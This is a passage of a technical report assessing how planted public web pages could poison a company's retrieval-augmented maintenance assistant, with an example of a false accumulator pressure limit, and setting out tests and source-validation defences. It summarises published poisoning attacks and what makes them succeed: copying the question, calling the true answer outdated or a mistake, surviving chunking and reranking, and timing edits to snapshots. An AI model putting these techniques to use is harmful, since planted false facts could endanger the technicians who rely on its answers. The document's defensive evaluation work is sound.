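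The researchers tested it on three collections: BioASQ (biomedical literature), FinQA (financial reports) and TiEBe (news events). They ran 1,000 trials on each, adding one poisoned document per trial and then asking one of the collection's own questions, which the attacker had never seen. In one version, the attacker tried to change a single fact, while in the other, the poisoned document had to falsify claims from across the whole source.

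| Collection | Documents | Attacker's target | Poison in the top five | False answer, if retrieved | False answer, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 40,100 | One fact | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| FinQA | 2,110 | One fact | 99.7% | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| TiEBe | 3,110 | One fact | 100% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| BioASQ | 40,100 | Whole document | 40.2% | 46.8% | 18.8% |
| FinQA | 2,110 | Whole document | 40.5% | 42.7% | 17.3% |
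| TiEBe | 3,110 | Whole document | 89.7% | 17.5% | 15.7% |

The last column isn't in the paper. The published attack success rate covers only trials in which the retriever returned the poison, so the rate over all trials is the product of the two preceding columns. For a single fact on BioASQ, it is 0.757 × 0.783, or about 59%, compared with the published 78%. The published figures fit this reading closely, since 78.34% is 593 successes out of 757 retrievals.

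BioASQ is the most relevant collection for Keldmoor because it is by far the largest, and the A40 attack targets a single fact. A success rate of 59% is high for an attacker who can't see the system. The choice of surrogate made little difference to retrieval. For example, documents refined with an OpenAI embedding model reached the top five for 75.1% of questions on an unrelated open model. Adding keyword search or a reranker to the target system lowered the overall rate only to about 57%.

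The invented questions were also close to the real ones. Their average similarity to the real question about the same document was 0.82, against 0.43 for the closest set of questions about any other document. These figures may overstate how well an attacker could guess, since each question in these collections has a matching document that answers it. A technician's questions may not match a manual so closely.

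A more serious limitation for judging resemblance is that, in each trial, the researchers drew the attacker's starting document from the target collection, and the original stayed in the index. The attacker therefore began with the text that answers the test question. The results provide much less evidence about an attacker who has only similar documents, rather than ones from the collection itself.

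Two of the paper's other experiments give limited evidence on how close the text must be. In one, the attacker started from a paraphrase of the source, which lowered the overall BioASQ rate from 59% to 52% for one fact and from 19% to 17% for a whole document. The attacker therefore doesn't need the exact wording, although a paraphrase still contains all the same facts. The other experiment used a minimal version of the attack, without its later refinements. The poison still reached the top five in 47.2% of trials and changed the answer in about 24%, so a good part of the attack's success comes from having the right document, before any tuning.

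A better test of similarity would start from a different document on the same subject, such as a rival's accumulator manual, but none of the paper's experiments does that. I suspect the success rate would fall, mostly because the attacker would target the wrong questions. An attacker who already knows that technicians ask about the A40's pressure limit wouldn't have that problem.

### The missing evidence from company data

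BioASQ, FinQA and TiEBe are public collections. *MIRAGE* presents them as a realistic test because their documents are long and specialised, but their resemblance to a company's private documents is an assumption. The same is true of the 2023 collections. None of the attacks described here was tested on a real company's documents.

Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) write in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* that nobody could release a real company collection of comparable size and variety without breaching confidentiality. However, they privately compared some internal documents from Onyx, the AI software company where most of them work, with BrowseComp-Plus, a collection from the open web.

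| Average similarity | Onyx's documents | Open-web collection |
|---|---|---|
| Between a document and its ten nearest neighbours | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Between two documents in the same cluster | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Between two documents in different clusters | 0.36 | 0.20 |

Company documents were much more alike, presumably because they keep returning to the same products and projects. This could hinder or help a planted page. The page faces more close competitors for a place in the top five, but the right document also has a smaller lead over its neighbours, so a page that fits the question slightly better could displace it. The figures come from one company and measure similarity only within each collection. An attacker relies on the similarity between a company's documents and public ones, which the study didn't measure.

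Sun and colleagues also built a synthetic collection of about 500,000 documents for an invented company, with chat threads, tickets, outdated information and internal jargon. Keyword search led to a correct answer for 68.8% of their 500 questions, and embedding search for only 51.4%. Embedding search did worse even on questions the team had phrased to avoid the documents' own words, with 32.8% correct compared with 44.8% for keyword search. The team suggests this is because embedding models learn from public web pages, which contain few project codenames, tickets or internal messages.

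If that explanation is right, a retriever searching a store that holds both public prose and internal notes might handle the public prose better, and rank a well-written web page above a terse service bulletin that gives the right answer. The synthetic collection holds only internal documents, so it can't show whether this happens. The team has released the collection and the software that generates it, so somebody could add public pages and planted ones and measure the result. For now, what we know about how internal names and writing styles affect poisoning is mostly inference.

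### Measuring the overlap on logged questions

Keldmoor has a log of its technicians' real questions, which outside researchers lack. It can use the log to measure how often public text already competes with its own.

Keldmoor draws 500 logged questions at random, runs each through its retriever, and labels every chunk in the top five as public or internal. If the system has a reranker, Keldmoor should label the top five chunks after reranking, since the model receives those. When the top five include a public chunk, an engineer checks whether any internal chunk among them also addresses the question. For a question about pressure, an internal chunk about repainting the press frame doesn't count.

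Let *Q* be the set of questions, *T(q)* the top five chunks for question *q*, *P* the public chunks, and *I<sub>q</sub>* the internal chunks that address *q*. The two figures to report are the share of questions for which any public chunk appears, and the share for which public text has no internal competitor:

$$\text{exposed}=\frac{|\{q\in Q:\ T(q)\cap P\neq\varnothing\}|}{|Q|},\qquad \text{uncontested}=\frac{|\{q\in Q:\ T(q)\cap P\neq\varnothing,\ T(q)\cap I_q=\varnothing\}|}{|Q|}$$

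Keldmoor's results, all invented, are as follows.

| Top five chunks | Questions | Share | What an attacker would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public chunk | 360 | 72% | Write a new text that outranks at least the fifth chunk |
| A public chunk and a competing internal one | 105 | 21% | Alter a public page, and have the model prefer it to the internal chunk |
| A public chunk and no internal competitor | 35 | 7% | Alter a public page |

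Public chunks are in the top five for 140 of the 500 questions, or 28%. The question about the A40's pressure limit is one of the 105 contested ones, because the service manual also gives the limit. The 35 uncontested questions are mostly about fault symptoms that only the forum describes, so Keldmoor would lose those answers if it deleted the forum to solve the problem.

Competition from correct documents makes poisoning less likely to succeed but doesn't prevent it. In *MIRAGE*, raising the number of correct documents in the BioASQ collection from one to five lowered the poison's success rate once retrieved from 78% to 63%. The 105 contested questions are better protected than the other 35, but Keldmoor shouldn't rule them out as targets.

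Nor are the 360 questions without public chunks safe. The count describes the store as it is today, before anyone has tried to attack it. A planted page can fit a question much better than any existing public page does, and it only has to beat the fifth-ranked chunk. Keldmoor can estimate how hard that is by subtracting the best public chunk's score from the fifth chunk's score:

$$\text{gap}(q)=s(q,c_{(5)})-\max_{c\in P}s(q,c)$$

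Here *c*<sub>(5)</sub> is the fifth-ranked chunk. Suppose it scores 0.81 and the best public chunk scores 0.80. A small improvement to that public page would bring it into the top five, so the question belongs near the top of the review list. If the best public chunk scores 0.45, an attacker would have to write something quite different from what is now public. Attackers often do write new text, so the low score offers less protection than it seems to.

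A random sample of 500 questions is enough for a rough answer, though the true uncontested share could plausibly be from 5% to 10%. A bigger problem is that a random sample contains mostly common questions, and the most dangerous ones may be rare. Keldmoor should write out every question whose wrong answer could injure someone, then run and report those separately so that a reassuring average doesn't hide them.

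The company can also check how well an outsider could predict what its retriever returns. It builds a second index from the public pages alone, using a public embedding model that it doesn't use itself, and runs the same questions. For each question, it compares the five highest-ranked public chunks in the two indexes. If the lists share three chunks, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. The Jaccard similarity is lower, 3/7 or about 0.43, because the two lists contain seven different chunks between them. Keldmoor can use either measure as long as it uses the same one throughout. A high overlap means that an attacker could test an attack on public pages and expect similar results from the company's retriever. A low overlap is weak evidence of safety, because the attacker may have a better surrogate or the same model as the company.

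These figures go out of date whenever the store changes. Wang and colleagues added about 1,980 documents to an index of 7,920, and roughly a fifth of the original top-50 results dropped out. The remaining results kept their order, so the others dropped out only because new documents ranked above them. If Keldmoor adds another large public source, some internal chunks now ranked fourth or fifth will drop out of the top five, and some of the 105 contested questions may become uncontested. Keldmoor should rerun the count before the new source goes live, and again if it moves public text into a separate index.

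## Estimating whether a planted page would change an answer

The overlap figures show where public text could affect Keldmoor's answers, but not how often a planted page would change one. For the A40, an attacker needs four things to happen. The crawler has to collect the page, the retriever has to place one of its chunks among the candidates, the reranker has to keep that chunk, and the model has to give its figure rather than the one in the competing chunks. The chance of a false answer is the product of the four probabilities:

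$$P(\text{false answer})=P(C)\times P(R\mid C)\times P(K\mid R)\times P(A\mid K)$$

*C* stands for collected, *R* for retrieved, *K* for kept by the reranker and *A* for adopted in the answer. Each factor after the first is conditional on the page getting through the previous stage, so Keldmoor can multiply them without assuming that the stages are independent.

Published attack success rates, including *MIRAGE*'s 59% for a single altered fact, nearly always leave out the first factor.

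### The product for Keldmoor

Suppose the assistant's retriever returns 20 candidates and a reranker keeps five. The table compares planting a limit of 260 bar in a post on the hydraulics forum with planting it in a Wikipedia edit made at a random moment. The 0.007 is the chance, worked out earlier, that a snapshot includes an edit lasting 2.5 hours. The other figures are invented.

| Planted text | Collected | Retrieved | Kept | Adopted | False answer |
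|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Untimed Wikipedia edit | 0.007 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.002 |

The wording is the same in both cases, yet the forum post is about 130 times as likely to produce a false answer.

Collection is the most important factor for Keldmoor. Halving any factor halves the product, so each one's importance depends on how far Keldmoor can lower it and whether an attacker can raise it again. An attacker can raise the last three by writing a better page, as several research teams did in the experiments below, but better writing has no effect if the crawler never visits the page.

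The attacker will also choose the easiest source, so Keldmoor gains nothing by making Wikipedia even safer while the forum stays at 0.90. Keldmoor should calculate the product for each source in its register that could answer the question, and treat the highest result as the risk.

The 30% also applies to a single question. If 20 technicians ask about the A40 while the post is in the index, Keldmoor should expect about six false answers. The chance of at least one is between 30%, if all 20 questions have the same outcome, and 90%, if the outcomes are independent once the crawler has the post. Technicians phrase the question differently, so the chance is probably well above 30%.

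### Retrieval and generation in PoisonedRAG

PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues' attack, is the usual starting point for estimating the later links. They derived two conditions that a poisoned text must meet. It must reach the top-k results for the target question (the retrieval condition), and a model that reads only this text must give the attacker's answer (the generation condition).

The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question matches it perfectly but contains no false answer for the model to reproduce. The team therefore built each text from two parts, one that resembles the question and one that states the false answer, and also tested each part alone. These are the results with five poisoned texts per question on Natural Questions, a public set of questions that people typed into Google.

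| Poisoned text contains | Share of the top five that was poisoned | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 100% | 3% |
| Only the false passage | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

The paper's best-known result is the 97% attack success rate, measured on 100 questions with short factual answers, using Google's PaLM 2 and a collection of 2,681,468 clean passages. The rate was 95% with a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, so a text written for one particular question still seems to be retrieved when the collection is large.

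The middle row is more relevant to Keldmoor because its passages contained nothing designed for the retriever, much like an ordinary web page that happens to be wrong. They still changed 69% of the answers, and 100% and 57% on the other two question sets.

The attack also remained fairly effective when conditions changed. Its success rate fell from 97% to 87% when another model reworded the questions. Against an agent that could search several times before answering, it succeeded for 52–72% of questions, depending on the question set.

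### Poison that has to outnumber the correct passages

PoisonedRAG's 97% success rate is little help in estimating whether a planted page, once retrieved, would change an answer at Keldmoor. PoisonedRAG added five texts per question and its system retrieved five, so the model usually read only poisoned texts and rarely had to choose between a false passage and a correct one. The success rate fell when the system retrieved more passages. It was 41% with 50 passages, about a tenth of them poisoned.

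Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that an attack of this kind is a weak threat because the attacker has to place several texts where the system will collect them, which takes more work and gives the defender more chances to notice. They also checked how many correct passages the poisoned texts have to outnumber. For most of 50 ordinary questions, fewer than three of the top five passages were relevant, so five poisoned texts are enough to fill the whole list.

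A calculation shows the cost of needing a majority. Suppose each planted text has a 30% chance of reaching the model, independently of the others. An attacker who plants five texts and needs three of them to get through will succeed about 16% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}0.3^{i}\,0.7^{5-i}\approx 0.16,\qquad 1-0.7^5\approx 0.83$$

An attacker who needs only one has an 83% chance with the same five texts, and 30% with a single text.

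The defender can also add correct passages. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues did this, the success rate of PoisonedRAG with one poisoned text per question fell from 69% to 14%. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by an overlapping team, shows the same effect. It tested 13 attacks on five standard question sets, then on versions with a moderate or large number of extra correct texts. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% with a moderate number of extra texts and to 3% with a large number.

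Some of that drop happened because the correct texts pushed the poison out of the results, and some because the model relied on the correct texts instead. The benchmark's retrieval scores help to roughly separate the two effects. They are F1 scores, which combine the share of retrieved passages that were poisoned with the share of the poison that was retrieved. With a moderate number of extra texts, PoisonedRAG scored 0.48 and changed 11% of answers. The rewritten version of CorruptRAG, the attack that Zhang, Chen and colleagues proposed, scored slightly lower, at 0.40, but changed 50%. When correct passages were present, the model was evidently much more likely to adopt CorruptRAG's text than PoisonedRAG's.

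For Keldmoor, whether genuine sources would outnumber a planted page depends on the question. A false limit for the A40 would compete with at least two sources if both manuals reach the top five. For the 35 uncontested questions in the overlap count, a single planted page could be a majority.

### Attacks with a single text

CorruptRAG adds one text per question. The text mentions the correct answer but presents it as outdated, which gives the model a reason to disregard the other passages. This attack changed 84–98% of answers across three question sets and four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. PoisonedRAG, limited to one text and without access to the retriever, still changed 52–83% in the same tests, so CorruptRAG overstates its case in claiming that PoisonedRAG works only if poisoned passages outnumber correct ones.

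Adding correct passages did much less against CorruptRAG, which still succeeded for about 80% of questions. In the benchmark, though, its success rate fell from 88% to 20% with the largest number of extra texts. A store with dozens of correct statements of the same fact is hard to poison, but few company stores contain that many.

The attacker has to know both the question and its correct answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest asking the target system in advance. An outsider can't do that at Keldmoor, but wouldn't need to for the A40, because the supplier publishes the limit.

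*DenialRAG* tested a related idea with one text of at most 100 words, which names the correct answer, calls it a mistake and explains how the mistake arose. Removing this denial and leaving only the false claim lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points on average. Adding more correct material around the text made little difference, and two small models still adopted the false answer for 83% and 93% of questions when the context included 19 clean passages. This last test placed the poisoned text directly in the context, so it measures how often the models adopt the false answer, not how often the text would be retrieved.

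The attack in *ToxicRAG* presents the false answer as the result of a recent change and attributes it to several authorities. It succeeded for 61–91% of questions, but the collections were very small. The Natural Questions index held 115–127 clean passages and 100 poisoned ones, so nearly half of it was poisoned. HotpotQA had 200 clean passages. The largest collection had 9,139 clean passages from MS MARCO's web pages and gave the lowest success rates, 61–63%.

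The MS MARCO runs suggest that the attack failed mainly at retrieval. At least one poisoned text reached the top five for 66% of questions, and a small Llama model gave the false answer for 62%. If those false answers came from retrieved poison, the model gave the false answer about 94% of the time when poison was retrieved (0.62 ÷ 0.66). In a separate test with up to 100,000 clean documents, ToxicRAG's success varied less with corpus size than CorruptRAG's, but each data point came from one run with one small model.

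*ToxicRAG* also repeated CorruptRAG's original version and got success rates of 28–58%, far below the 84–98% in the earlier paper. The models, question samples and scoring all differed. A success rate depends on the set-up as much as on the attack, so Keldmoor can't simply insert a published rate into its chain.

In all three attacks, the planted text describes the correct answer as outdated or wrong. This is a problem for Keldmoor, which collects the supplier's pages so that the assistant will follow a revised limit. If someone posts on a forum that the supplier has changed the A40's limit to 260 bar, the model can't determine from the text alone whether the revision is real.

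### How much survives chunking and reranking

Researchers disagree about how much these results exaggerate the danger. Many of the experiments index each poisoned text whole, use no reranker and word each question exactly as the attacker expected.

Hu and colleagues tested earlier attacks with 128-token chunks and three retrieved passages. On questions about the Harry Potter books, the best of four earlier attacks succeeded 54% of the time against a system using Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Rewording the questions lowered the earlier attacks' success by a further 40–50%. They then trained a small language model to write poisoned text that still works after being cut at random. This attack, Confundo, succeeded 88% of the time with texts averaging 31 words, and rewording the questions lowered its success by only 7%.

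Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found a steeper fall. Three earlier attacks succeeded for 84–96% of questions in a system with only a retriever and a model. With chunking and a reranker, the same attacks succeeded for 12–37%. The June 2026 paper explains part of the loss with a measure called the signal retention rate, which divides the best chunk's similarity to the question by the whole document's:

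$$\text{SRR}=\frac{\max_{c\in D}s(q,c)}{s(q,D)}$$

If a poisoned document *D* scores 0.90 against question *q* and its highest-scoring chunk *c* scores 0.30, the rate is 0.30/0.90, or 0.33. The median rate for the three attacks was 0.30–0.34 with 128-character chunks. Nie and colleagues estimate that a chunk needs about 0.70 to survive reranking reliably, and every document from the earlier attacks was below that.

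That figure is weak reassurance for Keldmoor, because 128 characters is only about 20 words, and AWS's default chunk of 300 tokens is roughly nine times as long. Even at 512 characters, the largest size in the study, the earlier attacks retained around 0.7. The low result is also surprising for PoisonedRAG, because its texts include a copy of the question, and a chunk that kept the copy whole should still have scored well.

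A 100-word planted passage is about 130 tokens. If it sits at a random point in a long page that the system divides every 300 tokens, the chance that a boundary splits it is 129/300, or 43%. OpenAI's default chunks are 800 tokens long and overlap by 400 to preserve context, so a passage of up to 400 tokens, true or false, always appears whole in at least one chunk.

Nie and colleagues' adapted attack succeeded for 89–96% of questions in the full pipeline. Each part of its text makes sense alone and answers the question directly, and rerankers score such text highly. But in the main experiments, the attacker had public models of the same type as the target's retriever and reranker. When the team left the reranker out of the attack's design, the success rate with GPT-4o fell from 92% to 56%.

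The studies differ most about what a reranker contributes. Hu and colleagues used a standard public reranker, which lowered Confundo only from 88% to 78% and didn't weaken the best earlier attack at all. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained rerankers on clean documents from the same field as the questions, with no examples of attacks. They used Llama 3 8B and 500 questions from the Natural Questions dataset.

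| Attack | False answers without a reranker | With a trained reranker |
|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten by a language model | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| False passage with no copied question | 37.0% | 27.6% |

Training may not explain all of this difference. Yang and colleagues also appended the question to every candidate before reranking, so a poisoned text no longer gained an advantage from containing a copy of the question. Keldmoor could take both steps. The reranker also raised accuracy on clean data, from 33.4% to 37.4%.

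The reranker removed most of the advantage attackers got from special constructions, but a plain false passage, which directly answers the question, kept about three-quarters of its effect (last row).

Yang and colleagues also designed an adapted attack, which follows rules for writing text that rerankers score highly and then changes about 1% of the characters. They report strong results even with one poisoned document. An attacker can follow the writing rules without access to the reranker, but needs access to make the character changes. If Keldmoor trains its own reranker and keeps it private, an attacker has to use a surrogate for that step.

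The two sides of this dispute mostly describe different attackers. Someone who copies an attack from a 2024 paper may do badly against an ordinary pipeline, while someone who has read the 2026 papers may do nearly as well as the original figures suggested. Keldmoor should use the lower results for the first attacker and the higher results for the second, rather than average them.

### Which models researchers have tested

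Most of these experiments used models that were small or already old. *ToxicRAG* used models with 4–8 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues' main models had 7–9 billion. Nie and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max. Hu and colleagues included Gemini 2.5 Pro in their tests, and Confundo's success rate stayed between 86% and 92% across all the models they tried.

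*DenialRAG* tested the newest models of any of these studies, including GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash. None of the studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026, so they provide no direct evidence about assistants that use those models.

The results don't show that newer models resist poison better. The table averages *DenialRAG*'s published rates over its three question sets, with one poisoned text per question.

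| Model | Plain false claim (PoisonedRAG) | "The old answer is outdated" (CorruptRAG) | "The old answer was a mistake" (DenialRAG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 77% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 79% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 52% | 52% |

GPT-5.5 resisted the denial better than GPT-4o, but adopted the supposed update far more often. *DenialRAG* suggests that a strong model can check a denial against what it learned in training, but can't easily rule out that something has changed since. If so, the A40 is a bad case for any model, because training probably gave the model no way to check either kind of claim.

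These figures may be too high for Keldmoor, for two reasons. The paper describes no chunking or reranking step. It also counts an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the response, so a model that mentions 260 bar to reject it would count as fooled. Zou and colleagues checked this kind of scoring by hand and found a small error for GPT-4, with an attack success rate of 97% when scored automatically and 92% when people judged the answers. The error could be larger for newer models if they discuss conflicting sources at greater length.

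### A test with harmless marker facts

Keldmoor can measure the last three links itself without putting a false pressure limit anywhere. It uses marker facts, which are made-up details that would do no harm if believed. For example, one page says the inspection sticker on the T17 bracket is green, and another says it is violet. No press contains a T17 bracket. The green page stands in for the service manual, and the violet page stands in for the planted page.

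The test runs on a copy of the index that technicians can't reach, with the same chunking, embedding model, reranker, language model and system prompt as the live assistant. Keldmoor should pass the marker pages through its normal ingestion software instead of writing chunks by hand, so that the test covers text extraction and chunking. Keldmoor shouldn't post the marker pages on the forum, where other organisations' crawlers could pick them up, and it should delete the copied index after the test.

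Keldmoor writes 60 such pairs, varying the kind of fact and the page length. Some planted pages should state the marker plainly and others should present it as a revision, since models respond differently to the two. A colleague who hasn't seen the planted pages then writes five versions of each question, in the style of the technicians' logged questions. If the same person wrote both the pages and the questions, they would probably share wording, which would inflate the retrieval rate.

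Keldmoor first runs all 300 questions with only the correct pages in the index. This baseline shows how often the assistant already fails to answer "green", and whether it ever says "violet" without the planted page. Otherwise, Keldmoor might blame the planted page for an ordinary mistake. *DenialRAG* kept only questions that the clean system answered correctly. Keldmoor should report results for that subset and for all 300 questions, because frequent failures on clean data are also a problem.

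The planted pages then go in and the same questions run again. These are Keldmoor's invented results:

| Stage | Questions | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Asked | 300 | |
| Planted chunk among the 20 candidates | 240 | 80% |
| Planted chunk among the five that the reranker kept | 168 | 70% |
| Answer gives the planted fact | 101 | 60% |

The overall rate is 101/300, or 34%. Multiplying by the forum's 0.90 for collection gives the 30% in the first table. A person should read at least a sample of the answers and count separately those that give both colours and tell the technician to check, because they are much less dangerous than a confident "violet".

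For each question, Keldmoor should count only the planted chunk written for that question. *ToxicRAG* counted any poisoned text, including texts written for other questions, so its reported retrieval rates may be too high.

Keldmoor can also use the separate counts to decide what to fix, since the overall 34% could be the same whether the problem was mainly in the reranker or the model. If the reranker kept 95% of the planted chunks, Keldmoor could try training it on clean company documents, then rerun the test to see whether the 95% falls. If the reranker removed most of them but the model adopted nearly all the rest, filtering or voting among the retrieved passages may help more than a better reranker.

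Training gives a model no information about a T17 bracket, so this marker is a fair stand-in for the A40 but a poor one for widely known facts. Keldmoor should run a second set of markers that have no correct page, to represent the 35 uncontested questions.

### How many questions a zero result needs

Suppose the test finds no false answers at all. With *n* independent questions and no successes, the highest true rate that is still consistent with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

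$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Questions with no false answer | Highest plausible rate | Chance of seeing zero if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | under 0.01% |

An engineer who tries ten questions and sees nothing wrong can't rule out that one planted page in four would work. Even 300 questions may provide less evidence than the table suggests, because five versions of one question tend to succeed or fail together. If they always do, Keldmoor's 300 questions count as only 60, and the highest plausible rate is 4.9%.

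A zero can be even less reassuring when the planted chunk is rarely retrieved. Suppose Keldmoor asks 100 questions, the chunk reaches the model for only four of them, and the model adopts none. The overall rate of false answers is probably below 3%, but four trials are too few to measure adoption, which could be as high as 53%. If an attacker wrote a page that the system retrieved every time, the overall rate could be that high too. Keldmoor should therefore also test the model with the planted chunk placed directly in its context, as *DenialRAG* did, and repeat the test until there are enough trials to measure adoption.

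## Checking sources before their text is indexed

Source validation means checking, before a text is indexed, where it comes from, who can change it and whether anyone has altered it. This lowers the chance that a planted page gets into the store, which is the first factor in the A40 calculation. Keldmoor's invented figure for this chance was 0.90 for a post on the hydraulics forum.

Keldmoor can run eight checks in the order below. The automatic checks, which need few resources, come first, so engineers only have to read what remains after them.

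| Check | Attack it stops | Attack it misses |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved sources | A new website that nobody vetted | A false post on an approved forum |
| Confirmation of who controls the domain | A stranger who buys a lapsed name | An intruder on a site that still has its old owner |
| Fixed copy with a hash | A silent change to an approved page | A page that was already false at approval |
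| Publisher's signature | A forgery by someone without the key | A false text signed with the real key |
| Waiting period | An edit that somebody soon reverts | A plausible error that nobody notices |
| Comparison with the previous version | A changed figure on a known page | A false figure on a new page |
| Human review of high-stakes facts | A false figure that the reviewer can check elsewhere | A fact that nobody had marked as high-stakes |
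| Trust tier on every chunk | A forum post that competes with a manual | A false figure in the manual itself |

### Approved sources and domain owners

A list of approved sources works only if the crawler collects nothing else. Keldmoor should approve the narrowest path that contains the material it needs, such as the supplier's folder of manuals, and stop the crawler from following links to other domains. Each entry should have an expiry date, or the list will keep growing.

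Official advice on lists of approved sources is mixed. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency issued with CISA, the FBI and cyber agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends using only authoritative sources where possible. But for text crawled from the web, the agencies call decisions about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient". Keldmoor can act on both points if it still checks pages from approved sources before indexing them.

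The next check is whether the domain still belongs to the same owner. Keldmoor can save the registration details when it approves a source and have software compare them before each crawl. Carlini and colleagues used a similar test to look for past attacks, searching one image dataset for domains that had changed their images and apparently changed hands. They found three. A domain squatter had bought one and was serving advertisements from it. The other two still belonged to their original owners, whose domain records had lapsed for a time. Keldmoor should expect some false alarms like these, but it can resolve each with a phone call.

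If the owner has changed, the source should lose its approval until somebody approves it again. *資料投毒與知識庫污染* ("Data poisoning and knowledge-base contamination"), a security practitioner's post (Eric, 2026), lists domains that keep a high trust score after changing hands as one of the common ways poisoned text enters a knowledge base.

### What a hash or a signature proves

Changing "210 bar" to "260 bar" in a manual completely changes its hash, the short fingerprint that a function such as SHA-256 computes from the text. Nobody has published a practical way to write a second text with the same SHA-256 hash.

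Keldmoor should store a copy of each approved page and its hash on its own server. A hash published on the supplier's website is much less useful, because an intruder who can replace the manual there can also replace the hash. If the page's hash at the next crawl matches the stored one, the text hasn't changed and needs no further review. If it differs, the page goes on to the later checks.

A match doesn't show that the text is true. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, a guide that the Australian Cyber Security Centre released with agencies from seven other countries, warns that these methods verify data only against its source and can't reveal changes made before publication. If someone alters the A40 page before Keldmoor first collects it, later hash checks will accept the false figure.

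Hash checks also flag harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues compared a dataset's original images from 2018 with what the same addresses served in 2023. Of the 2.9 million images still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so discarding every mismatch would have removed 62% of the images still available. A looser fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep more, but the team rejected it because attackers can craft changes it misses. It would suit Keldmoor even less, since a false pressure limit differs from the true one by a single digit.

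A better remedy is to hash only the extracted text, without menus or layout. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026), a proposed defence for government systems, also removes invisible characters and hidden text before hashing. Keldmoor must index the same cleaned text it hashed. If it indexed the original page, an attacker could get hidden text into the index without changing the hash.

A digital signature helps readers verify a text's origin. The publisher signs the text with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that somebody with the secret key signed this exact text, but not that the signer checked the facts in it, such as a pressure limit, or that the publisher still controls the key. According to the NSA guidance, content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, also can't establish whether the content is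 true.

Keldmoor should get the public key from the publisher directly, because an intruder who can change the website could also replace a key posted there. It also shouldn't treat the padlock in a browser as a signature, because the padlock shows that the connection reached a server for that domain, not who wrote the page.

Many public pages have no signature to check. Suppose that, of Keldmoor's four public sources, only the standards body signs its documents, and that Keldmoor signs its own files. Signatures then cover 52,000 of the 140,000 chunks, or 37%. Patil offers a formula for such partial coverage, in which *p* is the share of documents with valid signatures and ASR is the attack success rate:

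$$\text{ASR}_{\text{with signatures}}\le(1-p)\times\text{ASR}_{\text{without}}$$

This formula holds when every document is signed and the system rejects unsigned ones, but it may not hold when only some are signed. It implies that signing 37% of the store would cut the attack success rate by at least 37%. However, an attacker who can't forge the standards body's signature will post on the forum instead, and a single post may be enough.

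### Waiting for bad edits to disappear

A waiting period gives a site's own editors time to remove a false edit before Keldmoor indexes it. Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia take a snapshot, hold it for a day, apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in that time, and then release it. By then, editors would have reverted about 90% of the bad edits they eventually catch.

Keldmoor doesn't need to wait for Wikipedia to adopt this, because every article's edit history is public. If an attacker changes an article for ten minutes on June 1, just as the snapshot reaches it, Keldmoor can find the reversal in the history on June 2 and index the restored text. It should accept corrections only from established editors, because otherwise an attacker could use the waiting period to delete a true statement.

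How long to wait before indexing a page depends on who reviews the source. A committee approves the standards body's pages before publication, so delaying them achieves little. Forum moderators act on complaints about spam and abuse. A week's delay would give them time to remove much of the spam, but they probably would not remove a polite post that gives the wrong pressure limit.

Waiting also makes answers stale. If Keldmoor collects a source every *T* days and then holds the text for *W* days, a genuine change takes on average

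$$\frac{T}{2}+W$$

days to reach the index. For Wikipedia, which Keldmoor collects twice a month, a one-day hold raises the average from 7.6 days to 8.6. For the forum, which it collects daily, a week's hold raises it from half a day to 7.5 days, which is 15 times as long.

A stale answer can be as dangerous as a poisoned one. Suppose the supplier discovers a defect and lowers the A40's limit from 210 bar to 190. While Keldmoor holds the new page for checking, the assistant keeps telling technicians that 210 is safe. For facts that could injure someone if wrong, Keldmoor should suspend the answer as soon as a change arrives and have the assistant refer the technician to an engineer. An attacker could use this rule to block answers by posting false changes, but withholding an answer does less harm than giving a pressure limit that could burst the accumulator.

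### Comparing versions and reviewing facts

When the hash shows that a page has changed, software can compare it with the old copy and mark the differences. Keldmoor should look for changes to numbers, units, part names and words such as "not", because the amount of changed text is a poor guide to the danger. The attack on the A40 changes only one digit. Carlini and colleagues point out that there is no realistic limit on how much a web page may change between visits, so a large change isn't suspicious in itself.

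The comparison should use the last version that a person reviewed, even if the crawler has collected newer ones. Otherwise an attacker could raise the limit on the page by 5 bar a week and reach 260 bar after ten weeks, with no single change large enough to attract attention.

A new page has no earlier version to compare it with, so Keldmoor can keep a short table of high-stakes facts, listing each fact's approved value and the name of the engineer who confirmed it. Any incoming chunk that gives a pressure for the A40 that differs from the approved value goes to a reviewer, whichever site it came from.

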